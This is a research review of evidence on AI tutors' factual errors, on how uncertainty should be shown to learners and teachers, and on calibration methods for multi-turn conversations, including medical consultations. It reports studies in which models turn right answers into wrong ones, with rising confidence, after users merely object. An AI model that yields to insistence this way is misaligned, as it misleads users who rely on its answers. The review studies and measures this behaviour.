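Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners cope with a chatbot's mistakes. They had 177 college students and adults work through introductory statistics problems with a chatbot, which they programmed to make certain factual errors for some participants. Participants could also consult an online textbook and search engines, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems with a button under each answer. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), an announcement from Li's university, reports that participants had about a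 15% chance of reporting an error, on average. Those who met errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

Some participants may have noticed an error without reporting it, but the fall in accuracy suggests that most believed what they read. The study was quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

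Many participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. That works for an expert, but a beginner knows too little to notice a conflict. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, and Li told Stevens News that its eloquent, confident answers encouraged this assumption. Participants who trusted the chatbot less caught more of its errors. Accuracy fell furthest among women and among participants who knew little about the subject, while non-native English speakers and people new to chatbots were less likely to report errors.

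### Are the stakes as high as in medicine and finance?

Researchers disagree about how serious such mistakes are. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) counts tutoring among the high-stakes uses of language models. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI tutors, draws on research on learning to explain that people build new information into what they already know, so a false idea is far harder to correct than to prevent. For example, a pupil who learns to calculate growth by dividing by the later figure may then get compound interest wrong too.

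One view is that a tutor's mistakes have lower stakes than mistakes in medicine or finance, and do harm more slowly. A wrong explanation of quartiles doesn't physically harm anyone, and the learner will probably meet the topic again in a lesson, a textbook or a test. Mistakes can even be useful. *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites earlier research in which pupils who worked through and corrected wrong solutions understood algebra better than those who studied only right ones. But this benefit depends on someone noticing the mistake.

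The second view seems closer to the truth for everyday tutoring. Uncertainty reports can still be useful there, because low stakes don't lower the threshold for checking if checks are also quick. If a check takes a pupil one minute and an unnoticed misconception takes twenty minutes to correct, the threshold is 95%, as in the earlier worked example. Checking a step may also teach the pupil something, which would offset some of the time it takes.

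A mark that counts towards a qualification is much more like a medical or financial decision. It can determine whether someone gets a university place, it may be hard to change after a deadline, and the school is accountable for it.

### How often do AI tutors make mistakes?

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam at the University of Munich. Seventy students worked through up to 38 tasks each. The model had the lecturers' correct solution to every task, yet 167 of its 2,389 pieces of feedback, or 7%, contained at least one error. Its feedback was free of errors on only 13 of the 38 tasks.

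The errors mostly affected the students who most needed help. The published counts imply that about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers was faulty, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right ones.

Some of the errors were easy to spot. One question asked how much more a household spends on holidays for each extra euro of income. Ten students correctly answered 0.3021 euros, but the model's feedback marked this wrong and gave the correct figure as 30 cents. Most students would see that the two amounts are practically the same, though an unsure one might not.

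Herklotz and colleagues worry more about errors that "silently" introduce a wrong idea. In 30 cases, the model treated a variable showing whether a household had any children as the number of children. A student could easily accept that as the right way to read a regression. Yet 93% of the students who answered a survey rated the feedback as useful, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a tutor is accurate.

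Two tasks accounted for more than a third of the faulty feedback. In almost half of its feedback on one of them, the model kept using an old table after the exam had introduced a new one. A lecturer who read five random pieces of feedback on that task would have had about a 97% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Gupta, Reddig and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 110 algebra problems, and on average 85.5% of the final answers were right. These results are already dated, because the newest model tested was OpenAI's o1-preview. The researchers also had people pose as students and ask the models for guidance. Reviewers judged 90% of these dialogues to be good tutoring, but only 56.6% were free of errors. A model can make a mistake in any message of a dialogue, so if each message is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-message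 dialogues contain no error.

Subjects without a single right answer may be harder for AI tutors. The University of Wollongong describes a trial of SmartTest, a chatbot that law students used to practise. When the questions were realistic legal problems, 40% to 54% of conversations contained inaccurate or misleading feedback, compared with 6% to 27% for simple short-answer questions.

Newer models would probably get more of the algebra right, but they might still make errors like those in Munich, several of which came from misreading the table or the marking guide. The standard for comparison is also high, because textbooks and older, rule-based tutoring software have error rates at or close to zero, as the assessment company No More Marking points out.

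### What if all the feedback is wrong?

One randomised experiment seems to contradict the finding that errors harm learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) assigned 252 learners to four groups and had each learner solve twelve mathematics problems. Three groups received feedback from a language model. The feedback was never wrong for one group, wrong half the time for another and always wrong for the third. The fourth group received no feedback.

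Learners whose feedback was always wrong improved significantly, and by more than learners who got no feedback. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, which made them think harder about the problems. Learners who already knew more were better at recognising wrong feedback.

This is weak reassurance about real tutors. A learner soon has reason to distrust a tutor that is wrong every time, but not one that is wrong 7% of the time. The group with half-wrong feedback didn't improve significantly, which fits this explanation, although a real gain can miss significance by chance. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, errors that learners failed to detect harmed their learning and their belief in their own ability.

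*Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of feedback in statistics teaching, cites earlier research in which the most damaging feedback told students that a wrong answer was right. Unlike a student whose right answer is rejected, a student who gets this feedback has no reason to check the answer again.

### The LearnLM trial

The best evidence that AI tutoring can work in schools comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), which reports a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi. They tested LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Pupils who got the first question in a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor alone or to LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The supervisor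 read every message LearnLM drafted and could approve, edit or replace it before the pupil saw it.

| Outcome | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors on the first two outcomes. Its lead of 5.5 percentage points on the next unit is promising but uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4.

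The published error rate is 0.1%, or five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. But the researchers looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten. The count therefore excludes any error that a tutor approved, so 0.1% is a minimum. Even if tutors missed nine out of every ten errors, the rate would be about 1.4%, well below GPT-4's rate in Munich. LearnLM's task was also easier, because the platform supplied the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it.

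Correcting facts was a very small part of the supervisors' work. They sent 76.4% of the drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. Of the edits they made, 44.3% adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience, and 19.5% changed the tone. No group used LearnLM unsupervised, so the trial can't show how pupils would have done without the supervisors.

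A more recent experiment did leave the tutor unsupervised. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 American adults to write equations for fencing problems. After each wrong answer, one group talked with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had been given the correct equation and told not to reveal it at once. The tutor guided people to the right equation after 131 of 206 errors, or 64%. The tutored group then scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar problems than people who had read explanations, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They did no better on two questions that went beyond the practised skills, and their session took nearly twice as long.

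Success in such experiments doesn't guarantee success in ordinary lessons. Asher and colleagues summarise a two-year trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the online school Khan Academy, in 18 American middle schools. Khanmigo raised test scores by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. The typical pupil used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes.

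### Wrong answers and answers given away

Even a chatbot that makes no mistakes can harm learning by doing the work the pupil needed to do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with high-school mathematics students, in a trial described in Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice, one group used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. The GPT Base group did 48% better than the textbook group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. GPT Tutor prevented this drop, though its users learned no more than the textbook group.

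Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. But the American broadcaster KQED reports that the chatbot solved only half of the problems correctly. Its method was wrong 42% of the time, and its arithmetic was wrong 8% of the time.

The trial can't fully separate the two causes, because GPT Tutor, unlike GPT Base, both withheld answers and had the correct solutions, which removed most of its errors. To tell the causes apart, researchers would need one chatbot that gives away only right answers and another that withholds answers but sometimes gives wrong hints.

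Other experiments suggest that copying caused most of the harm. In the fencing study, people who saw the correct equation after making their own attempt learned about as much as those who also read an explanation. Seeing an answer may therefore be harmless if the learner has tried first. In the experiment by Steinbach and colleagues, people still learned something even when the feedback was always wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt-Moderated LLMs for Math Tutoring* (Steindl, Brunner and colleagues, 2025), university students who had help from a language model did better than a control group after the help ended, so access to a chatbot isn't always harmful.

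Confidence scores can reduce only the harm from wrong answers. A tutor that was always right and perfectly calibrated could still give away every solution, and a pupil who saw "99%" beside each one might be even more tempted to copy.

### What should a tutor tell a learner about its doubts?

A confidence percentage is hard for a beginner to use. A pupil who reads that an explanation is 80% likely to be right still doesn't know which step to doubt or how to test it, so it is more useful for the tutor to suggest a particular step to check.

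Hazra and colleagues describe a pupil solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 who asks whether *x* is 2. A poor tutor replies that *x* is 5 and writes out the whole solution. A better one asks the pupil to put 2 into the equation, which gives 11 instead of 20. Hazra and colleagues recommend this because it makes the pupil think, but it also protects against the tutor's own mistakes. If the tutor had wrongly claimed that *x* was 6, the same check would give 23. The check needs only arithmetic, so the pupil doesn't have to trust the tutor or know how to solve the equation.

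Definitions and concepts can't be checked this way. If a tutor is unsure how to explain an ordinal variable, it can send the learner to a page of the textbook or to a teacher. It can also state what it relied on. In Munich, a note that the feedback used the table at the start of the exercise would have given students a chance to notice that this was the wrong table.

A tutor can't ask for a check at every step, since the pupils in the LearnLM trial lost patience with too many questions. The software could use a confidence score to decide which steps to ask about, even if the learner never sees the score.

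A general warning that a tutor can make mistakes doesn't necessarily make learners rely on it less. In an experiment by Nagashima and colleagues, 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo used mathematics software with a cartoon fox that gave hints. Some read that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others read only that they should pay attention to its messages. Pupils who had seen the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75, but made about as many errors. The fox's hints contained no mistakes, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped pupils catch any. Class cancellations also left too few test results to measure learning.

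A chatbot that hedges every answer has a similar weakness. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found that learners adopted fewer wrong answers from a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Learners may have discounted good explanations along with bad ones. Making the chatbot less wordy helped learners detect logical errors.

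Hedging may also confuse a beginner about the subject itself. "The median is probably the middle value" could suggest that statisticians haven't settled the definition. A tutor can avoid this by stating settled facts plainly and expressing doubt only about what it may have got wrong, such as a calculation or its reading of the pupil's handwriting.

When students start using a chatbot may matter as much as how the chatbot words its answers. Li suggests that teachers withhold chatbots when students first meet a concept and allow them later, such as when they are revising for a test. By then, students know enough to notice some of the errors.

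### Sending doubtful exam scripts to a teacher

When a model marks exams, the teacher, rather than the learner, can act on its uncertainty. The simplest way to do this is to recheck the marks the model is least confident about. But a school should care more about whether an error would change a student's result.

Suppose a model marks two exam scripts, and the pass mark is 50. It gives the first script 82, with a 30% chance that the mark is wrong but only a 1% chance that the right mark would change the student's grade. It gives the second 49, with a 10% chance that the mark is wrong and an 8% chance that the student should have passed. If a wrong grade is fifty times as bad as having to mark a script again, a teacher should re-mark any script with more than a 2% chance of a wrong grade. That means re-marking only the second script, even though the model's estimated chance of a wrong mark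 is higher for the first.

As in medicine and finance, confident errors would go unreviewed. If the marking guide gives the answer as "30 cents", a model could reject every answer of "0.3021 euros" with high confidence, so none of them would reach the teacher. Random spot checks on each question, as in the Munich example, would catch this kind of error.

Student appeals are a poor substitute for these checks because students have little reason to challenge a mark that is too high. Such a mark may also leave them believing that their wrong answer was right.

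### Choosing a reply under uncertainty

A tutor can also be unsure how to teach. The same mistake might call for a pointed question, a small hint or a direct explanation, and good teachers often disagree about which. Daheim and Gurevych tested ways for software to take this uncertainty into account. Their system generates 32 possible replies, estimates the probability *p* that each teaching strategy is the right one, and scores the usefulness *u* of each reply under each strategy. It then sends the reply with the highest expected usefulness,

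Σ *p*(strategy) × *u*(reply, strategy),

where the sum runs over the strategies.

They compared this rule with a more cautious one, which scores each reply by how useful it would be under the least favourable plausible strategy. In a made-up example, a pupil has a 70% chance of needing a question about one step and a 30% chance of needing an explanation.

| Reply | Usefulness if a question is right | Usefulness if an explanation is right | Expected | Worst case |
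|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What did you do to both sides here?" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| "Have another look at your working." | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.4 |

The first rule picks the specific question. The cautious rule picks the vague reply, which is never very bad but seldom much help.

Something similar happened in the experiment. A separate model scored tutoring quality, and replies chosen at random averaged 0.858, compared with 0.892 for those with the highest expected usefulness and 0.809 for those chosen by the cautious rule. The system's estimates were poor, since the strategy it rated most likely matched the human teacher's only 47.3% of the time. To be 95% sure of including the right strategy, it had to keep about three-quarters of the strategies as plausible, and the cautious rule then tended to choose replies that were generic or gave the solution away.

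Language models played the students in these dialogues, so the higher score doesn't yet show that real pupils would learn more.

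## What happens to a model's confidence as a conversation goes on?

A tutor that isn't sure whether a pupil needs a question or an explanation can learn more from the pupil's next message. Most calibration tests don't allow for this, because they give a model one complete question and score one answer. Real users argue with answers they don't like, and they often supply important facts late. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, for example, many people left symptoms out of their first message.

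An assistant's confidence should therefore rise as relevant facts arrive, but it shouldn't follow a user who merely insists.

In a made-up consultation, a woman tells a chatbot that her calf hurts. A sore calf has many causes, so the chatbot might be only 30% confident that a doctor should examine her today. She adds that only the left calf hurts and that it is swollen and warm, which could mean a blood clot, and the chatbot's confidence rises to 70%. When she mentions a ten-hour flight two days ago, its confidence rises to 90%. She then writes that she is sure she has pulled a muscle and that the chatbot should think again. Her message adds no new fact about her leg, so the confidence should stay at about 90%. If she had instead written that a hospital scanned the leg that morning and found no clot, the confidence should have fallen sharply.

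An objection is a reason for the model to lower its confidence somewhat if users object mainly to wrong answers, or if the user is a specialist. But "think again" from someone without medical training is much weaker evidence about the leg than the swelling is.

### Calibration at each turn

A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it. Zhang and colleagues define ECE@T as the expected calibration error (ECE) of the answers at turn *T* alone, so ECE@1 covers first answers. They also calculate a single ECE over all turns.

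Pooling the turns can hide errors, just as pooling patients with common and rare histories did in the first section. Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence, and 95 of its 100 first answers are right but only 65 of its 100 second answers are. The pooled ECE is zero, but ECE@1 and ECE@2 are both 0.15. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated overall, but the reverse isn't always true.

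### How objections affect confidence

Zhang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 2,000 questions from each of three collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science) and Natural Questions (real web searches). They replied to each answer with an objection picked at random from eight types. One asked whether the model was certain, another claimed that most people would disagree, and others insulted the answer or proposed a different one. They objected to right and wrong answers equally often, so an objection was no evidence that the answer was wrong.

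The confidence score was the average probability per token. On TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 6.43% for first answers to 26.41% after one objection, because the model became much more overconfident. It changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than it corrected wrong ones.

In conversations where confidence rose after the objection, the model went from a right answer to a wrong one 23.7% of the time on average. A system that skipped a review because confidence had gone up would therefore accept a newly wrong answer in nearly a quarter of these cases.

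Other ways of measuring confidence had the same problem. When the researchers asked Llama to state its confidence, the ECE on TriviaQA rose from 21.96% to 41.72%. When they measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, the ECE rose from 19.77% to 28.10%. Gemma 2 9B was steadier, and its ECE using token probabilities rose from 10.20% to 15.46%.

Part of the cause may be that token probabilities depend on the whole conversation. If a user has just proposed "Sydney", that word becomes more probable in the reply, whether or not it is right. One of the paper's comparisons supports this explanation. When the researchers recalculated the confidence in Llama's later answers from the original question alone, leaving out the argument, the ECE stayed between 7.0% and 9.4% over five turns. In the consultation, this method would also leave out the swelling and the flight, so it isn't a general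 solution. It also did little for Qwen 2.5 7B, whose ECE stayed above 20% at every turn.

### MTCal and ConfChat

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called MTCal to correct a model's confidence during a conversation. They run many conversations and record each answer's token-probability score and whether the answer is right. They sort the answers at each turn into groups with similar scores, and use each group's accuracy as the target confidence for all its answers. If 50 second-turn answers score between 0.8 and 0.9 and 30 of them are right, the target for all 50 is 0.6. A small network learns to predict these targets from the language model's last layer of hidden states, and the language model stays unchanged. They can't train the network on ECE directly, because sorting answers into groups makes ECE jump instead of changing smoothly.

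The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Questions | Token probabilities, ECE@1 | Token probabilities, ECE@2 | MTCal, ECE@1 | MTCal, ECE@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.43% | 26.41% | 5.04% | 2.31% |
| SciQ | 7.32% | 21.56% | 5.39% | 6.39% |
| Natural Questions | 24.12% | 34.97% | 5.18% | 6.07% |

The separate targets for each turn matter. A version of the method that pooled all turns reached an overall ECE of 8.36% on TriviaQA, but its ECE@2 was still 21.29%.

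MTCal improved the Brier score more modestly, from 0.222 to 0.200 over all turns on TriviaQA. Reporting 50% for every answer would give 0.25. The paper reports no AUROC, so it is hard to tell how much better MTCal's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

One of the paper's examples shows what MTCal detects. The model was asked to name the first monarch of the House of Lancaster and correctly answered Henry IV, with a confidence of 0.65. It kept this answer through two objections, and the confidence rose to 0.69 and then 0.75. After another objection it switched to Henry of Grosmont, and the confidence fell to 0.44. The objections contained no facts about English history, but a model may be more likely to keep an answer that its training supports well, so confidence can reasonably rise a little when the model keeps its answer after a challenge.

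ConfChat uses these scores to change what the model writes. At each step, it runs MTCal on the five most probable next tokens and scores each token as 0.4 times its probability plus 0.6 times its MTCal confidence. In the first turn, it picks the token with the highest score. In later turns, it scores each token twice, once from the first question alone and once from the whole conversation, and adds the two scores.

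Suppose "Canberra" scores 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.2 after the first question, but after an objection "Sydney" scores 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.3. The totals are 1.0 for "Canberra" and 0.8 for "Sydney", so the model keeps its first answer. In the experiments, ConfChat raised accuracy on first answers by 1.3% on average and kept it fairly stable under repeated objections. It did better than warning the model to be careful about users' claims or adding the confidence score to the conversation as text.

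ConfChat could be harmful when later messages add facts, because it keeps giving weight to an answer that the model formed without them. In the consultation, the first message alone might suggest a pulled muscle, and ConfChat would still give that answer weight after the woman mentioned the swelling and the flight. The researchers tested it only with objections, so they can't say whether it stops a model from changing its answer when it has good reason to.

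The experiments also differ greatly from the uses in finance, healthcare and education that motivate the paper. The three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and answered general-knowledge questions in one to four words. Each conversation ended when the answer changed, or after five turns, so the results don't show whether a model ever returns to the right answer. MTCal worked nearly as well on the two collections it wasn't trained on, but those too consist of short factual questions. Both methods need access to the model's hidden states, and ConfChat requires extra calculations for every candidate token.

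### Confidence as clues accumulate

A separate team from Cambridge and Fudan universities used guessing games to study conversations in which the user only helps (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*). One language model, the hinter, has a secret city or object and gives a hint at each turn. Another model guesses and reports whether other answers still fit. The game ends when the guess is right and nothing else fits.

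The researchers kept only the games that reached this point, 226 about objects and 223 about cities. They then replayed the hints to four open models, which guessed after each hint. Partway through one game, the hints have narrowed the answer to a tropical, inland city in south-east Asia. The answer is Bogor in Indonesia, but several other cities still fit, so even a right guess at this stage deserves low confidence. The researchers also used two sets of quiz questions that have a single right answer from the start and become easier with each clue.

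To measure calibration, the researchers sort guesses by how much of the game has passed. The fifth hint of ten falls in the same group as the second of four. With *B* groups,

InfoECE = (1/*B*) × Σ |accuracy − average confidence|.

Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence, whereas InfoECE groups them by stage of the conversation. A low InfoECE therefore shows only that average confidence matches average accuracy at each stage. The model could still be no more confident in its right guesses than in its wrong ones.

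Kendall's tau measures how consistently confidence rises over a game. It compares every pair of turns, subtracts the number of falls in confidence from the number of rises, and divides by the number of pairs. Confidences of 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 form six pairs, with five rises and one fall, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The size of a rise doesn't matter, so 0.90, 0.91 and 0.92 give the maximum of 1.

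Even an ideal assistant wouldn't always score 1, because new facts raise a calibrated assistant's confidence on average, but not every time. Suppose it gives 70% to one diagnosis and 30% to another, then asks a question with two equally likely replies. One reply would raise the first diagnosis to 98%. The other would lower it to 42%, leaving the second diagnosis ahead at 58%. The assistant's confidence in its leading diagnosis would rise from 70% to 78% on average, but in half of such consultations it should fall to 58%.

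### Does the evidence settle the answer?

Common ways of measuring confidence did badly in the games. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested asking the model for a number, counting matching answers, and P(TRUE), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. They also proposed P(SUFFICIENT), the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether the hints so far are enough to establish that the answer must be the one it gave.

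The table shows results from the city game for Llama 3.1 70B, whose guesses were right 18.6% of the time over all turns. The last three columns come from a control experiment in which the researchers replaced a real hint with a useless one, such as that people live in the city.

| Score | InfoECE | Tau | Average before the hint | After a useless hint | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
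| Asking for a number | 65.5% | 0.17 | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Agreement | 56.9% | 0.03 | 52.4% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| P(TRUE) | 80.0% | 0.03 | 88.2% | 88.1% | 95.2% |
| P(SUFFICIENT) | 5.3% | 0.82 | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |

Only P(SUFFICIENT) came close to the model's accuracy or rose steadily over a game. With some other models, a longer conversation alone raised confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B, a useless hint raised P(TRUE) from 73.6% to 85.4%, slightly more than a real hint did.

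However, this was the best case for P(SUFFICIENT). On the object game with Llama 3.1 8B, agreement had an InfoECE of 18.1%, compared with 41.1% for P(SUFFICIENT). With Qwen 2.5 72B on the city game, P(SUFFICIENT) fell by about 12 or 13 percentage points whether the hint was useless or real. The researchers count a fall after a useless hint in the method's favour, but an ideal score wouldn't change, because a useless hint adds no evidence.

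P(SUFFICIENT) also measures something different from a confidence score. If five cities fit the hints equally well, a guess has a 20% chance of being right, but the chance that the hints settle the answer is zero. Doctors rarely have evidence that rules out every alternative, and must often act on a diagnosis that is very likely but not certain. P(SUFFICIENT) therefore seems more useful for deciding whether to ask another question than for telling a patient how likely a diagnosis is to be right.

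Confidence also depended on how the facts were presented to the model. When the researchers condensed each game's hints into a short summary in a single message, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average. But on the object game, P(SUFFICIENT) fell from 34.8% to 15.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 63.1% to 13.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A confidence threshold set using conversations may therefore not work on summaries.

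### MedConf: comparing a patient with a diagnosis

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, whose 27 confidence methods came up in the first section, applies the same idea to medical consultations. The researchers took 583 cases from three collections and gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 increasing amounts of each patient's information, starting with about 1% (one exchange or one sentence) and continuing with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. At each level, the model had to name a diagnosis without a list of options. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the amount of information.

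When researchers simply asked models for a confidence score, the average score rose almost in step with accuracy over the six levels, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.99. But the scores were poor at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68 even for the best way of asking. A model's average confidence can therefore rise with its accuracy while its scores give little help with an individual patient.

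Medical vocabulary makes token probabilities an especially poor measure of confidence. In one case, a model wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning. The first token, "Ant", had a low probability, but once the model had written it, the rest of the word was almost certain. The average token probability was 0.754, which mostly reflected the word's predictable spelling. Checking whether repeated answers agree also fails to catch repeated mistakes. A model told only that a patient has a fever may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training text.

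In MedConf, the paper's own method, the model first makes a diagnosis. Software then finds 15 relevant passages in medical sources, and the model uses them to list the expected symptoms, each marked by importance. The model labels each symptom as supported by, missing from or contradicted by what the patient reported, then weighs these labels to give a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the paper's example, a patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model suggests appendicitis. The fever fits, but decisive symptoms are missing, so the score is 30.

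MedConf's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80 over the six combinations of model and collection, which was 0.02 to 0.11 higher than the best competing method in each. Its scores also changed less when the researchers restated one or two earlier exchanges in different words, varying by 12% of their average, compared with about 48% for scores from simply asking the model. Users who insist on a claim often repeat it in new words like this.

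The list of missing symptoms is useful in itself because it shows the assistant what to ask next. But MedConf compares the patient with only one diagnosis. If two illnesses share most of their symptoms, both could score highly, and the score wouldn't show that the evidence can't distinguish between them.

The researchers also used the scores to run simulated consultations. The software asked the virtual patient another question while the score was below a fixed threshold, and gave a diagnosis once the score rose above it.

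| Score | Average utterances per consultation | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 5.2 | 24% |
| Agreement | 18.0 | 30% |
| Asking for a number | 25.0 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.8 | 36% |

Token probabilities were high from the start, so consultations that relied on them ended too early. MedConf matched the accuracy of simply asking with about seven fewer utterances, although a different threshold for each score might have changed the ranking. Even the best systems were wrong in almost two-thirds of consultations, which is far too often for a system that can only ask or diagnose.

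### Accuracy also falls during conversations

A model's confidence score can become wrong if its accuracy falls during a conversation and the score stays the same. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 tasks, such as writing code and solving school mathematics problems, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole task at once. When they received the same pieces together as a list, they kept 95% of their whole-task performance, so rewording the tasks into pieces caused little of the loss.

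In one task, a model must work out how long someone needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting may answer three hours. The right answer is five, because he gains only 12 snowballs an hour. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered too early like this, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on them. The models also wrote overlong replies and neglected facts from the middle of the conversation. The published version, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), makes clear that the scoring was generous, because a model got credit for its best answer at any point.

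Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The researchers ran each conversation ten times, and the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Confidence scores based on agreement can miss this variation if the software regenerates only the last reply, because all the repeats follow the same earlier mistake and may well agree. The software would have to rerun the whole conversation to find the variation.

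The drop in performance could also leave a confidence score miscalibrated in conversations if an engineer calibrated it on complete questions. Laban and colleagues report average performance of about 90% on complete tasks and 65% in conversations. A score that correctly averaged 90% on complete tasks would be 25 points too high in conversations if it didn't change.

These models are old, but newer ones have the same problem to varying degrees. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards, the average loss in accuracy fell only from 39% to 33%. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found a smaller loss when the user only adds facts. They gave 200 school mathematics problems to GPT-5.5 and varied how the user's request changed before the final question.

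| What the user does before the final answer | GPT-5.5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| States the whole problem at once | 99.0% |
| Adds two facts later | 96.0% |
| Corrects two facts | 97.0% |
| Switches to a related task twice | 87.5% |
| Does all of these | 80.5% |

The results differ partly because Laban's team revealed every piece separately and used six kinds of task. In the mathematics test, switching tasks caused most of the drop in accuracy. Something similar could happen if a father asks a chatbot about his own dose of a medicine and then about his daughter's. The medicine stays the same, but his weight and age no longer apply. Both studies measured accuracy, not confidence, so they don't show whether the models' confidence fell too.

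Evidence from medicine is similar but harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tests models on real patients' follow-up questions and scores their answers out of 100. GPT-5's average fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku's fell by 25 points from 72.3. Follow-up questions may be harder than first questions, so the conversation itself may not explain the whole drop.

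Letting a model search documents doesn't remove the problem. This matters for the benchmarks in the finance section, which test whether models decline to answer from financial documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), some systems did worse as soon as the question was presented as a series of clues. Others found the right passages but failed to use them over several turns. But at least one model kept nearly all its accuracy, so the loss isn't inevitable.

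Models can also learn to hold back an answer until the user has supplied the facts. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small models to do this, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in conversations from 44.7% to 71.7%. The simulated users never corrected or withdrew anything, so the test doesn't show whether such a model would revise an answer properly.

### When to ask, answer, revise or hand over

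The threshold rule from earlier in the report compares the loss from an error with the loss from a review, but in a conversation the assistant can also ask a question. Suppose a wrong answer counts as a loss of 100, handing the case to a person who gets it right as a loss of 15, and a question as a loss of 2 for the user's time and patience. If the assistant is 70% confident in its diagnosis, answering now has an average loss of 30, so handing the case over is better than answering.

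The question described earlier has two equally likely replies, which would move the confidence to 98% or 42%. At 98%, the assistant can answer at an average cost of 2. At 42%, the leading diagnosis has only a 58% chance of being right, so the assistant should hand over at a cost of 15. These costs average 8.5, and the question adds 2, so asking is the best choice at 10.5. A question that could move the confidence only to 75% or 65% isn't worth asking, because the assistant would hand over in either case, at a total cost of 17.

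Asking another question is therefore useful only if the reply could change what the assistant does next. The assistant can use a calibrated score to see how far its confidence is from the threshold, and a list of missing facts, like MedConf's, to choose a question that might move its confidence across. If no available question could do that, continuing the conversation only delays the handover.

An assistant should revise its answer when the user adds a fact, corrects one or points out a mistake in the reasoning. Software could check whether a revision had such a reason by listing the facts from the conversation, without the objections or the model's earlier answers, and having the model answer again from the list. If the model gives its original answer, the user's insistence probably caused the revision.

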